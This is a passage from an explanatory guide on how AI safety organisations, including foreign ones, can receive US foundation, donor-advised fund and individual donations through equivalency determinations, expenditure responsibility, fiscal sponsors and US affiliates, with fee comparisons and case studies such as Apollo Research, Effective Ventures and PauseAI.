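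Coefficient Giving typically doesn't see the ER reports that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation collects, or use them when deciding on renewals, so it advises grantees to spend as little time on them as possible. The reports can be short, but grantees still have to send them, because a missing report can create a tax problem for the host charity and delay later payments.

### Foreign governments and public universities

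A private foundation needs neither an equivalency determination nor expenditure responsibility to pay a foreign government, its agencies or its "instrumentalities" (broadly, bodies through which a government does its work). The same goes for international organisations that a US president has designated by executive order. The grant must still be exclusively for charitable purposes.

A public university may qualify as an instrumentality, but public funding alone isn't enough. The IRS cites a 1981 ruling that gives some guidance, in which it reasoned that a body wholly owned by an American local government should be treated the same way as a foreign government's instrumentality. A university that a state created by law, owns and controls therefore has a strong case. The case is weaker for self-governing universities that only receive state grants, as many British ones do. The funder will probably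 want to see the founding law and know who appoints the governing board.

An AI safety centre can use the exception only if it is legally part of the university. A separate foundation that its professors set up would need its own ED or an ER grant. A university that is not an instrumentality can still seek an ED as a school.

The exception is less certain for DAFs. The tax code's list of recipients that DAFs can pay without ER doesn't explicitly include foreign governments, so a host charity may ask even a foreign state university for more paperwork.

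### How long do the checks take?

Coefficient Giving's figures for 2024 show the median time from formal approval to payment:

| Type of grantee | In the US | Outside the US |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profits, excluding universities | 22 days | 40 days |
| Universities | 50 days | 76 days |

Foreign non-profits waited 18 days longer than American ones, and foreign universities waited 26 days longer than American ones. The gap between universities and non-profits was even larger, so American universities waited longer than foreign non-profits. A researcher in Oxford who could receive a grant through either the university or a small independent charity might therefore get it sooner through the charity. The median wait for foreign non-profits was slightly below the 45 to 90 days that Coefficient Giving commonly needs for an equivalency determination or expenditure responsibility, perhaps because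 some of them already had certificates.

These figures don't include Coefficient Giving's decision time. A typical investigation lasts one to three months, and conditional approval often takes another week or two. If the legal checks then take 45 to 90 days, a foreign group should expect to wait roughly three to six months from the start of the investigation and keep enough in reserve to cover salaries until then.

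### Choosing between ED and ER

| | Equivalency determination (ED) | Expenditure responsibility (ER) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Groups that match the US definition of a public charity | Any organisation with a charitable project, including a company |
| Cost | A fee for the written advice, though later funders can share it. NGOsource charged $250 for an existing certificate in 2021 | No certificate to buy, but staff time on both sides until the group has spent the money |
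| Time | Commonly 45–90 days at Coefficient Giving, and much less with a current certificate | Commonly 45–90 days at Coefficient Giving |
| Restrictions | Can cover general costs. The funder must not earmark it for lobbying | Stated charitable purpose only, no lobbying, limits on onward grants and often a separate fund |
| Reporting | The law requires no regular reports, though the funder may want updates | Yearly reports and a final report, and the funder must report the grant to the IRS |

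The Council on Foundations recommends an equivalency determination (ED) when the funder expects a long relationship, and expenditure responsibility (ER) for a single grant or when the group would struggle to produce its financial history. If an AI safety group qualifies for both and expects to approach several American funders, an ED is usually worth the effort because all of them can use the same certificate. With ER, each funder has to draw up its own agreement and collect its own reports. A group with one dominant donor may have to use ER, but this restricts it little if the grant is for a single research project that involves no lobbying.

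### Did the rules change in 2025 or 2026?

Congress last amended the law on ER in 2014, when it only removed an outdated phrase, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Taxes on taxable expenditures*, which covers laws into 2026.

In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to raise the tax on the investment income of large private foundations, by as much as 619% according to a Council on Foundations warning quoted in The Washington Times (2025). The Senate left the increase out of its version, and it did not become law. Senator Todd Young of Indiana, who had consulted a dozen foundations in his state, said the real target was a handful of large, nationally known foundations, according to an Associated Press report republished in Fortune (2025). The increase would have left foundations with less to give, but it would not have changed how they pay foreign groups.

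The Treasury and the IRS are planning new rules on foreign grants but have not completed any. In June 2026, Senator James Lankford asked the Treasury Secretary to prioritize finishing the DAF rules, though he also had concerns about the text proposed in 2023, according to the Council on Foundations' *Community Foundation Public Policy Update* (2026). New ER regulations are on the government's list of projects for 2026–27, but the listing does not change the rules for current grants. The Treasury also announced in April 2026 that it would revise Form 990, the annual return that public charities file. The revision will focus on government money and fiscal sponsorship, and the public can comment before anything takes effect, according to the National Law Review's *IRS Form 990 Is Changing; Here's Why Your Nonprofit Should Pay Attention* (2026).

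Several bills in Congress deal with foreign money coming into American non-profits, not with grants going out. The House Ways and Means Committee announced in July 2026 that it had approved two of them (*Ways & Means Committee Approves Legislation Boosting Transparency & Accountability*, 2026). The Foreign Funding Transparency Act would make tax-exempt groups report their total gifts from foreign nationals. The Stopping Foreign Influence in Elections Act would penalise a group that gives money to a political committee or a 501(c)(4) organisation within two years after accepting a foreign gift.

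The second bill could affect AI safety groups in the US, since Jaan Tallinn, one of the field's largest donors, is Estonian. The committee says the penalties are for large organisations. But the Council on Foundations' *Community Philanthropy Update* (2026) warns that a foreign gift of any size could expose a charity to a penalty for a later grant to a 501(c)(4), even if that grant was purely charitable. An American charity that took Tallinn's money might then have to stop funding 501(c)(4) groups that lobby for AI regulation.

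As of July 24, neither bill had passed the full House and neither had a Senate version, according to the Council on Foundations' *Council Connection* (2026). Both will lapse if they don't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The committee also approved a bill on fiscal sponsorship, which had a Senate version.

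## How does fiscal sponsorship work, and what does it cost and risk?

A new AI safety project often finds a funder before it has a legal entity that can accept the money. A fiscal sponsor accepts grants for the project, pays its bills and answers to the tax authorities for the spending. The sponsor usually charges a percentage of the project's funds and contributes no money of its own.

American lawyers label the forms of fiscal sponsorship with letters from a 1993 book by Gregory Colvin, a California lawyer. AI safety groups are most likely to encounter Models A and C.

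### Model A and Model C

In Model A, or comprehensive sponsorship, the project has no legal existence of its own. According to Ashgro's *FAQs*, a project that joins this US charity specialising in AI safety legally becomes one of the charity's own projects, and its leader becomes an employee. The sponsor receives the grants, signs the contracts, runs the payroll and files the tax returns. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, it also owns what the project buys and produces. Anyone who sues over the project's work will normally sue the sponsor.

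In Model C, the project belongs to a separate group that lacks US charitable status, such as a Czech association or a small company. The sponsor only accepts donations for the project and passes them on as grants, while the group does everything else. CultureWorks, a Philadelphia sponsor of cultural projects, lists this model as "Contributed-Only" on its page *Apply for Fiscal Sponsorship*.

| | Model A | Model C |
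|---|---|---|
| Legal position of the project | Part of the sponsor | Belongs to a separate group |
| Employer of the staff | The sponsor | The group |
| Owner of equipment and research | The sponsor, unless the agreement provides otherwise | The group |
| Tax returns and accounts | The sponsor's | Each keeps its own |
| The sponsor's main work | Payroll, bookkeeping, contracts and compliance | Vetting the project, making grants and checking reports |

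A team that hasn't registered a legal entity usually needs Model A. Model C better suits a foreign group that already has staff and a bank account and lacks only a way to receive American charitable money. Ashgro generally offers Model A, and the services that other AI safety sponsors advertise, such as payroll and hiring, also fit that model.

### Why the sponsor has to control the money

An American can deduct a gift to a charity because the charity, not the donor, then controls the money. If a sponsor forwarded payments to whichever group the donor named, the IRS could ignore the sponsor and treat the donor as having paid the group directly. An individual would then lose the deduction, and a private foundation might have made a foreign grant with neither an equivalency determination (ED) nor expenditure responsibility (ER). In a 1968 ruling, the IRS accepted that a charity may fund groups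 that are not charities, as long as it keeps control and discretion over the money and has records proving that the money was used for charitable purposes.

The sponsor must be able to turn down a gift, refuse an expense, stop payments, or move the money to another project that fits the donor's purpose. This is fairly easy under Model A, because the sponsor employs the people and pays the invoices. Under Model C, the sponsor must write these powers into a grant agreement and then use them, for example by paying in instalments and withholding the next one if a report raises doubts.

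Model C carries another risk for foundations. Under the Treasury's regulations on ER, a foundation that gives to a public charity may have made a grant to a second organisation if it earmarks the money for that organisation or has an agreement that lets it choose who gets the money. For example, if a foundation gives a sponsor $300,000 on the understanding that all of it will go to a Czech association, the foundation may still need an ED or ER for the association, and the sponsor has added a fee without saving any work. This problem doesn't arise if the sponsor selects the association independently, even if the foundation expects the money to go there. Model C sponsors therefore normally vet and approve a project before raising money for it.

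Under Model A, the sponsor and the project are one organisation, so a donor can name the project it wants to support. For example, the American research charity Rethink Priorities sponsored Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deception. Apollo asked its donors to pay Rethink Priorities and then send an email saying the gift was for Apollo.

Once the money belongs to an ordinary public charity, the ED and ER rules no longer apply to it. A public charity that runs no donor-advised funds (DAFs) can pay a contractor in Nairobi or fund a laboratory in Prague after whatever checks it considers adequate. A late report from the laboratory would not by itself make the sponsor liable for a 20% tax. The sponsor must still make sure the work serves its charitable purposes, keep records and obey US sanctions, and a cautious sponsor may copy much of the ER procedure.

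A sponsor's limits on political work apply to the projects it sponsors. Ashgro tells applicants that its projects cannot support election candidates and that Ashgro can devote only limited effort to influencing legislation. A sponsor's Model A projects are all legally part of one charity, so they share a single lobbying allowance. A policy group should ask how much of that allowance the other projects already use.

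### How a grant reaches a team abroad

Apollo Research had Rethink Priorities as its sponsor from its launch in 2023. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, supported it that June and later recommended another $2,178,700, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support*. A grant of this kind goes through several hands:

1. The funder decides that it likes the project. The foundation or DAF that will pay then runs its legal checks on the sponsor.
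2. The sponsor receives the money and records it in a fund that it uses only for the project.
3. The project's leaders set a budget and decide what to spend. The sponsor checks that each cost is charitable and within the grant's terms, then pays it.
4. The sponsor hires or contracts the staff in whichever countries they live.
5. The sponsor accounts to the funder and the IRS, using reports from the project.

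Apollo told donors that Rethink Priorities would assign it 100% of their gifts, but Rethink Priorities described its sponsorship as fee-based, so the fee presumably came out of Apollo's budget afterwards.

Hiring is often the hardest step for a foreign team. Rethink Priorities can employ people through its own American and British entities. In many other countries it uses an employer of record, a company that becomes the worker's legal employer, runs the local payroll and bills the sponsor. SparkWell, a sponsorship programme of the US charity Anti Entropy, offers its projects the same service through the company Deel, according to SparkWell's *Fees*. A sponsor can also pay people as contractors, which is simpler, but it may owe back pay and fines if it directs their work as an employer would. Staff pay is taxable as usual, whatever the sponsor's tax status.

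Both programmes have supported work in Brazil. Rethink Priorities set up Condor Camp, a training programme, as its own project and by 2023 listed it among the projects it sponsored. Condor Camp's first retreat brought together 13 Brazilian university students. SparkWell took on AI Safety Brazil, which aims to help the Brazilian state and civil society deal with AI safety and governance. AI Safety Brazil joined a 24-month track, and SparkWell expects projects to become independent organisations when their track ends.

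Sponsors differ in how open they are to people outside the US. One researcher from the Global South asked on LessWrong, an online forum, for an American to co-sign an agreement with a US sponsor called Social Good Fund, which the researcher said required a US resident (*Seeking US-based co-signer for fiscal sponsorship*). The post promised the co-signer no liability and no ongoing involvement. This is one person's account of one sponsor, but the proposed solution was a poor one because a co-signer who takes no part in the project can't help the sponsor control it. Ashgro, by contrast, works with projects in most countries, and a project called AI Safety Info credits it with working out how to pay a team spread around the world, according to Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*.

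### What sponsors charge

Sponsors often charge 6–10% of a project's income, and sometimes more, plus extra for additional operational help, according to a Rethink Priorities staff member's guide for founders. Current fees for AI safety projects run from 5% to at least 14%. Ashgro's fee depends on a project's size, staff and complexity. Convergence Analysis, a US charity that does its own AI safety and governance research, hosts a handful of outside teams for about 7% of what they spend, according to its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* lists the highest starting rate, but the fee can cover far more than bookkeeping, including recruitment, visa applications and event planning.

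| Sponsor | Fee | On $300,000 raised and spent in a year | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | Typically 5–10% of revenue | $15,000–30,000 | Projects focused on AI safety |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | About $21,000 | At least $100,000 of spending a year |
| SparkWell | 7% of funds raised | $21,000 | At least $10,000 in fees over the project's life |
| Rethink Priorities | Typically from 14% | From $42,000 | Varies with the project's needs |

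SparkWell's minimum fee affects any project that raises less than about $143,000 in total. A project that raised only $50,000 would pay 20%.

The cost also depends on whether the sponsor charges a percentage of income or of spending. Suppose a project receives a two-year grant of $600,000 in one payment, spends half in the first year and then leaves. A sponsor that takes 7% of income will have charged $42,000, while one that takes 7% of spending will have charged $21,000. A project that expects to leave early has reason to look for a fee on spending, or to ask for a refund of the fee on any unspent money it takes with it.

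### Is a sponsor cheaper than an independent organisation?

At a fee of 8%, a project with $300,000 a year in funding pays its sponsor $24,000. If it registers its own organisation instead, it has to pay for bookkeeping, payroll, insurance, tax returns and legal advice, and someone has to spend time on this work and on the board.

Suppose bookkeeping and payroll cost $10,000 a year, insurance $3,000, and annual returns and legal advice $7,000. If administration also takes a fifth of the time of an employee who costs $80,000 a year, that adds $16,000. The total is $36,000, which is $12,000 more than the sponsor would charge. A group with a volunteer treasurer could manage on much less, and one that has to pay for an audit would need more.

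These costs rise more slowly than the budget, while a percentage fee rises in proportion to it. On the figures above, an 8% sponsor is cheaper until the project spends about $450,000 a year, and a 14% sponsor until it spends about $257,000. These thresholds leave out the one-off cost of setting up a charity. Including it would favour the sponsor, especially for a project that may last only a year or two. Sponsorship doesn't remove all the administration, however. Convergence Analysis, for example, leaves its projects to recruit and manage their own teams and find their own funding.

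Larger groups do stay with sponsors. Apart Research, a Copenhagen group that runs research sprints and fellowships, has an annual budget of $954,800 and uses Ashgro as its sponsor, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*. At Ashgro's usual rates, its fee would be roughly $48,000 to $95,000. Apart could probably run its own finances for about $48,000, but it might still prefer Ashgro because an independent Danish group would have to get its American grants by one of the harder routes.

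### Which sponsors accept projects in 2026?

Rethink Priorities is taking expressions of interest but has few places. By the end of 2025, it had received 195 expressions of interest and supported 15 projects. Its former projects include Apollo and Epoch, a research group that forecasts the development of AI. Convergence Analysis invites applications from teams that can start within six months and have strong funding prospects. It promises an answer within two weeks of an introductory call and says a refusal often just means it has no room. Ashgro and SparkWell also invite projects to get in touch.

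Founders can find more names in the *Founder Toolkit* on the website AISafety.com, which Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026), in *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, introduced in April. Besides Ashgro, SparkWell and Rethink Priorities, the *Founder Toolkit* lists:

- Beacon, which works with researchers on catastrophic risks;
- the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which mainly helps university research groups;
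- Players Philanthropy Fund, a general sponsor with more than 600 projects worldwide.

A listed sponsor may not have capacity. Tides, a large general sponsor, ran four application rounds in 2026 and took about five to seven weeks after each deadline to decide. The last deadline was October 1, so new applicants can't start until 2027.

The available sponsors change quickly. When Rethink Charity, a separate organisation from Rethink Priorities, decided to end its sponsorship programme in 2022, it told projects that other sponsors could offer services at least as good for a similar price. Effective Ventures, one of the two examples it gave, had also decided to stop sponsoring projects by the end of 2023.

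### What happens when a sponsor closes?

Open Collective Foundation was an American charity that sponsored more than 600 community projects. On February 28, 2024, it announced that it would dissolve at the end of the year. In *Open Collective Foundation Dissolving Effective 12/31/2024*, Strode (2024) explained to the projects that the foundation had tripled in size after demand rose during the Covid-19 pandemic, but hadn't built the systems to support that growth and could no longer afford to fix the problem.

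The projects had much less time than the ten months to December suggests. The company Open Collective, which makes the software that the foundation used, published the main deadlines:

- March 15: last day to accept donations
- June 30: last day to employ staff
- September 30: last day to spend or transfer money

A project therefore had 16 days before its income stopped and four months before its staff lost their jobs. That is barely enough time to find another sponsor, even if one has room. A project could also set up its own charity, or spend its money and close. In October, *An update from Open Collective Foundation's Board of Directors* (Acuay and Westdijk, 2024) reported that many projects had found new sponsors or formed charities, but many others had been forced to close.

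The foundation closed while projects could still move their money. A sponsor that ran out of cash without warning would do more damage. Under Model A, the sponsor legally owns the project's balance, and its promise to spend that money on the project may be worth little if it has already spent it on its own bills.

Before joining, a project can look at the sponsor's recent tax returns and accounts, which are generally public for American charities. It should check whether the sponsor covers its costs from fees, how much it has in reserve and whether one project supplies most of its income. A very low fee may be a warning sign. One would-be applicant commented below the foundation's closure notice that he would gladly have paid a 20% fee.

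### Effective Ventures and the danger of shared risk

Effective Ventures (EV) is a pair of linked charities, one British and one American. By November 2022 it hosted about a dozen projects, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. That month the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, one of its donors, collapsed in a fraud scandal. The two charities later agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. Their chief executive in the US assured donors that future gifts would not go towards the settlement (Robinson (2023), in *EV updates*).

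So the projects did not have to use other donors' money to pay for the settlement, but they were affected in other ways. Britain's charity regulator opened an inquiry into the British charity. On legal advice, EV restricted what staff could say in public, including staff whose projects had nothing to do with FTX.

In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024), the same chief executive blamed many of the problems on growth without enough oversight. In mid-2022, EV had only one in-house lawyer, who had just started and covered only projects operating in the UK. Board members gave more time than most charity trustees do, but had to divide it among so many projects that each one got too little. The projects also had very different attitudes to risk. A lawsuit over one project could harm all of them, and a policy that suited a grantmaker could needlessly restrict a small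 research team.

EV announced in December 2023 that all its projects would leave, after most of them had said they wanted to. Robinson expected the process to take one to two years. In practice, it has been slower for some:

- 80,000 Hours (2025) completed its departure about a year and a half after the announcement.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism movement, had still not left when it reported on its work in 2025 (CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026)).
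- In accounts for the year to June 2025, Effective Ventures UK (2025) expected to separate from its remaining projects within the following year and to wind down "in 2026 or beyond". Its previous estimate had been 2025 or beyond, as Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) noted.

Open Philanthropy recommended $1.45 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism's costs of leaving EV, with $460,000 for EV's British charity (Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024)) and $990,000 for its American one. A five-person research team would need only a small fraction of that to leave its sponsor.

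Robinson also ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the projects due to leave, so he had an interest in the outcome. But he criticizes EV in his account, and he still thinks AI safety and related fields need sponsors, ideally new ones with enough lawyers and accountants from the start. A project choosing a sponsor can apply his criticisms by asking what the sponsor's other projects do, who would pay if somebody sued over one of them, and how much time the board spends on each.

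### Who keeps the money, contracts and research?

A Model C group can leave its sponsor fairly easily. It already employs its staff and owns its research, so the main question is what happens to donations that the sponsor hasn't yet passed on. Under Model A, almost everything belongs to the sponsor, and each item has to be transferred separately.

The sponsor can transfer a project's unspent balance to another suitable charity, but it cannot give the money to the founders or simply donate it to a company they own. Even another non-profit may not qualify. Open Collective warned projects that they might face constraints on moving money to its sister organisation for open-source software, which was tax-exempt under a different section of the tax code from charities.

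**Contracts and staff.** A landlord or cloud computing provider may have to agree to a new customer, and staff need new employment contracts. Anyone working in the US or UK on a visa the sponsor arranged may need a new visa before changing employer. This can affect many people at a large sponsor. Rethink Priorities, for example, has handled 32 successful visa applications for its projects.

An employer normally owns the **intellectual property (IP)** its staff produce at work, including code, datasets and course materials. When Apollo left its sponsor in January 2026 to become a public benefit corporation, it hired an outside firm to value the IP it wanted to take and paid the non-profit that price (Apollo Research, 2026). It needed to pay a fair price because charitable donors had funded the work, and the new company has private investors. Apollo hadn't decided the non-profit's future, but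 said the remaining money would go towards its existing mission, for example by supporting other work on AI evaluations. A project that becomes a charity can often get its IP free, because the IP stays in charitable use. 80,000 Hours split itself into a non-profit company that runs its services and a registered charity that receives donations and owns the IP.

Founders have the most bargaining power before they sign, so they should try to get these terms into the agreement at the start:

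- The sponsor will transfer the whole unspent balance, minus the project's debts, to a qualifying charity that the project's leaders propose.
- The project's name, website, data and IP will go with it, free of charge if the new owner is a charity and at an independent valuation if it is a company.
- The sponsor will keep employing the staff for an agreed period and help to transfer contracts.
- The sponsor will give at least six months' notice before it stops accepting donations or closes the programme.
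- The agreement lists every charge for leaving. One American sponsor, NOPI's *Is there a fee for fiscal sponsorship* shows, keeps 5% of money that moves between sponsors, which would be $5,000 on a balance of $100,000.

These terms can't fully protect the project. A sponsor that promised to hand over the money in all circumstances would give up the control that US law requires, so it will insist on approving the new recipient. A Model A project is part of the sponsor and can't sue it to enforce the agreement, so the founders should sign in their own names or through a separate association. A dedicated bank account, which SparkWell provides, makes it easier to see how much money the project has, but the account still belongs to the sponsor.

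### Is the loss of autonomy worth it?

Founders give up more control than they might expect from the fee. The sponsor can refuse a hire, a trip or a public statement because it would have to deal with the consequences, and it may require software or expense rules that don't suit the project. If the two fall out, the sponsor still holds the money and employs the staff.

In return, the team can start work almost at once. Apollo's chief operating officer said sponsorship let the team launch far more quickly than it could have alone, and Epoch's director said it saved his staff hundreds of hours. Rethink Priorities publishes both remarks to promote its service, so they aren't neutral evidence, but they fit what the sponsor does. Both groups needed to hire quickly, and their founders were more useful doing research than running payroll. The sponsor's right to refuse an expense can also help founders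 who have never managed a large grant.

For a project that has less than two years of funding or might fail, this is usually a good trade. It gets worse as the project grows and makes longer commitments, because the fee rises and there is more to transfer when the project leaves. Hive, a small animal welfare charity, originally planned to keep its AI project, now called Sentient Futures, in the long term. Experienced operations staff warned that long-term sponsorship can become a heavy burden for a small charity and leave it unclear who is responsible for what. *What we learned spinning out a project from Hive to Sentient* reports that the separation took about nine months, with both teams deliberately going slowly, and suggests that three to five months is often possible. A team that wants to be independent by January should therefore start the previous spring or summer, and find money for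 its first year of insurance, accounts and legal costs before it gives notice.

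## When does a group need its own US-registered affiliate?

A foreign group needs a US affiliate mainly if it wants to raise money from individual Americans. Someone in Chicago who gives $10,000 to a research group in Amsterdam can't deduct the gift, even if the group holds an equivalency determination (ED). EDs and expenditure responsibility (ER) only help foundations and donor-advised funds (DAFs). If she instead gives the money to an American charity that supports the group's work, she can generally deduct it, which saves her up to $2,400 if her top tax rate is 24%.

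Individuals could deduct gifts to charities anywhere until Congress changed the law in 1938, according to the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 63-252* (1963), a published ruling on how the tax code applies to particular facts. Deductibility now depends on where the charity was created, not on where it spends its money. Under the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 71-460* (1971), a US charity can do all of its charitable work abroad. Companies can deduct a gift to a trust, fund or foundation only if the recipient also uses it in the US. This limit doesn't list incorporated charities, which is a good reason to incorporate an affiliate.

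An affiliate also simplifies giving for foundations and DAFs, which need neither an ED nor ER to pay a US public charity. MATS, an American charity that trains AI safety researchers and also has a British company, received about $20 million in 2025 from payers that work with Coefficient Giving. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists roughly $15.5 million through two DAF hosts and $4.6 million from the Good Ventures Foundation. None of these payers should have needed an ED or ER.

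After its first five years, the affiliate has to pass the public support test itself. If nearly all its money comes from one family, it may become a private foundation. Other foundations would then have to exercise expenditure responsibility (ER) over their grants to it, and it would need either an equivalency determination (ED) or ER to fund its own foreign partner.

### Setting up an affiliate

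The founders first incorporate the affiliate in a US state. Delaware can process the filing within a day for an extra few hundred dollars. The articles need the same clauses on charitable purposes and dissolution that an equivalency determination (ED) requires. Delaware accepts a single director, but founders should plan on having at least three by the time they apply to the IRS.

The affiliate then needs an employer identification number, a tax number required to open a bank account and apply for charitable status. A founder with a US social security number can get it online in minutes, but other founders have to apply by post or fax, which adds about two weeks. It therefore helps to have an American on the board.

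The affiliate then applies for 501(c)(3) status on Form 1023, which costs $600 in 2026 and requires a description of its activities and a three-year budget. A small affiliate may be able to use the shorter Form 1023-EZ for $275. Inc Authority's *How to Apply for 501(c)(3) Status* (2026) gives the main limits as $50,000 of income in any of the next three years and $250,000 of assets. An affiliate that expects even one ordinary foundation grant will probably exceed the income limit.

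In early 2026, the IRS was deciding 80% of full applications within 191 days and 80% of short ones within 22 days, or 120 days if the short application needed further review. It had not yet assigned a reviewer to any full application submitted after September 8, 2025. Nonprofit Issues' *How do we acknowledge gifts when IRS hasn't recognized name change?* attributes the agency's delays to staff cuts.

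The IRS's *Applying for exemption* lists three compelling reasons for processing an application ahead of others: a pending grant whose loss would threaten the organisation's ability to keep operating, disaster relief by a new organisation, and delays that the IRS caused. For a pending grant, the affiliate should name the funder, the amount and the date it will lose the money, and explain how the loss would affect its work. It can't request faster processing with the short form.

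The fastest decisions take about 30 days. An adviser who has seen several dozen of these requests estimates that the IRS meets the requested date about 60% of the time, though it nearly always decides sooner than it would without the request. Successful requests typically involve a grant worth 10–50% of the first year's budget.

While an affiliate waits for the IRS to recognize its 501(c)(3) status, it can hire staff and open a bank account, and public charities can usually fund it. Foundations and donor-advised funds may hold back, since they would have to exercise expenditure responsibility until the status comes through. If the affiliate applies within 27 months of incorporating and the IRS approves, its status dates back to incorporation and earlier gifts become deductible. Individual donors lose the deduction if the IRS refuses.

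The affiliate must file an annual return even while its application is pending. The return is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after its accounting year ends, according to the IRS's *Topics for tax-exempt organizations ahead of May 15* (2026), and the affiliate can get an automatic extension if it asks in time. A charity that fails to file for three years in a row loses its tax-exempt status. Most states also require charities to register before they ask residents for money. Fees and exemptions vary by state, so a small board may have to complete many forms before making a national online appeal.

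### Why an affiliate can't just forward the money

Founders often picture an affiliate as an American bank account for the foreign group. The IRS calls this kind of arrangement a conduit, and donors lose their deductions just as they would with a fiscal sponsor that merely forwards money. The 1963 ruling covers five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Can individual donors deduct their gifts? |
|---|---|
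| A foreign group has a US charity set up to raise money, pay its own costs and send the rest abroad | No |
| Americans set up a charity whose charter commits it to sending its donations to a foreign group | No |
| An existing US charity agrees to run an appeal for a foreign group and tells donors that the money will go there | No, if they give for that purpose |
| A US charity reviews foreign projects, approves those that serve its own purposes and pays them from general funds | Yes |
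| A US charity sends money to a foreign subsidiary that it controls completely | Yes |

Under the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 66-79* (1966), an affiliate can raise money for one partner, although the earlier ruling, read alone, seems to leave little room for this. The 1966 ruling concerned a US charity whose name suggested that it existed to help a particular foreign organisation. Its American founders were not acting for that organisation, and its board reviewed each request for money. Once the board had approved a project, the charity could raise money for it by name. The IRS allowed donors' deductions because the board kept full control of the money and could withdraw its approval at any time.

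Suppose an affiliate's Dutch partner wants $80,000 for a study of how AI models behave when they detect that someone is testing them. Under the 1966 ruling, the affiliate would handle the grant roughly like this:

1. The partner sends a written request that sets out what it will do with the money.
2. The affiliate's board decides whether the study serves the affiliate's own purposes. The minutes should record its reasons, and any director who works for the partner should stay out of the vote.
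3. After approving the grant, the affiliate can start an appeal for the study. It must be willing to tell donors that the board can change its mind, and the simplest way is to put this on the donation page.
4. The affiliate refuses any gift that must go to the partner in all circumstances.
5. The partner reports periodically on its spending. The affiliate could pay $40,000 at first and the rest after a satisfactory report.
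6. If something goes wrong, the board withdraws its approval and uses the remaining money for another charitable purpose.

The ruling doesn't require instalments or conflict rules, though both are sensible, and it doesn't specify how many directors the two organisations may share. A cautious affiliate gives most of its board seats to people who don't work for the partner or sit on the partner's board, since a board the partner controls will struggle to show that it makes its own decisions.

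A foundation that earmarks its gift for the Dutch group may still need an ED or ER, as with a fiscal sponsor.

The IRS enforces the rule. *Determination Letter 201520013* (2015) revoked the charitable status of an American charity that funded a foreign religious and educational organisation with a similar name, and held that gifts to it were not deductible. *Determination Letter 201751015* (2017) concerned a charity that had sent money abroad without asking for proposals or documenting how its partner used the money. An insider had also cashed cheques and signed the receipts for the spending. This misconduct is far worse than a late report, so the case doesn't show how the IRS would treat an honest board with poor records. Both letters apply only to the charities concerned, but keeping minutes and grant reports is much less trouble than losing charitable status.

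### PauseAI and its separate boards

PauseAI's American charity, PauseAI US, registered in California on January 24, 2024. The Dutch foundation behind PauseAI Global dates from February 13, 20 days later (PauseAI's *Legal Information*). These dates suggest that the foundation did not create the American charity. A British PauseAI company is older than both. PauseAI says its national groups are responsible for their own strategy and typically have their own legal entities, and that their leaders meet regularly to coordinate.

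Before PauseAI US had its own charitable status, its founder, Holly Elmore, worked as an individual organiser, supported by a grant and by donors who gave about $400 to $10,000 each and didn't need a tax deduction. She then used Manifund, a US charity that runs a funding platform, as a fiscal sponsor so that she could approach foundations. Elmore wrote in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that she was setting up both a 501(c)(3) charity and a 501(c)(4) action fund, which could take more than a year and a half.

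American donors who want a deduction but prefer to support PauseAI Global can give to PauseAI US and state that preference in a message with the gift. PauseAI calls this a "non-binding preference", which is the right wording under the conduit rule because PauseAI US's board can still spend the whole gift in America.

This matters more since the two organisations fell out. In 2026, PauseAI announced that it no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US, objecting to attacks on people's character. Comments on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* quote the announcement and the view of Holly Elmore, who led PauseAI US, that working for AI companies is wrong and there is no "right" way to tell their employees so. She was still running PauseAI US when she appeared on a debate show later that year (Shapira, in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*). A donor who states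 a preference for PauseAI Global is therefore relying on PauseAI US, a charity whose leaders PauseAI Global no longer endorses.

The shared name also causes problems. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported on groups that faced questions after an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with "Pause AI" in the headline and a photograph of Elmore. One commenter on PauseAI's fundraising post, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, refused to give to PauseAI Global while it shared a name with Elmore's organisation. Another was considering giving to PauseAI US because it was a 501(c)(3) and most of the commenter's money was in a donor-advised fund (DAF). That donor may not have needed PauseAI US, since PauseAI Global's equivalency determination lets a DAF pay it directly.

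Other groups can reduce this risk but not remove it. A foreign group that owns its name can license it to the affiliate and keep the right to end the licence. The two boards can also agree in writing on who speaks for whom. The foreign group can't safely obtain a right to the affiliate's donations, because that would turn the affiliate into a conduit. If the founders want one organisation in charge, it is safer for the American charity to be the parent and control the foreign body, which is the fifth arrangement in the table. The foreign team then gives up its independence, which may be unacceptable to a group with its own members or a strong local identity.

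### Cheaper ways to reach American donors

A second organisation is usually too much work for a group with a few American supporters. An intermediary charity such as CAF America or the King Baudouin Foundation United States can accept their gifts, vet the foreign group and make the grant for a fee. The intermediary has to control the money, as an affiliate does, so donors can only recommend where it goes. Suppose an affiliate with a volunteer board would cost $12,000 a year in accounts, insurance and filings, and an intermediary charges 6%. The intermediary would then be cheaper until American gifts pass $200,000 a year. An affiliate might still be worthwhile below that amount if it also runs events or recruits supporters in the US.

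Wealthier donors can often recommend a grant to the foreign group from a donor-advised fund (DAF), which is even simpler. A group whose American supporters mostly have DAFs gains little from an affiliate.

The foreign group can also apply to the IRS for recognition as a public charity, using the full Form 1023. If the IRS grants it, foundations no longer need an ED, as *International Charitable Giving* explains. But individual Americans still can't deduct their gifts, because the group formed abroad. The group must also meet US filing requirements and keep passing the public support test. This could suit a group that many US foundations fund every year. Most others are better off with an ED, which doesn't require the group to file returns with the IRS.

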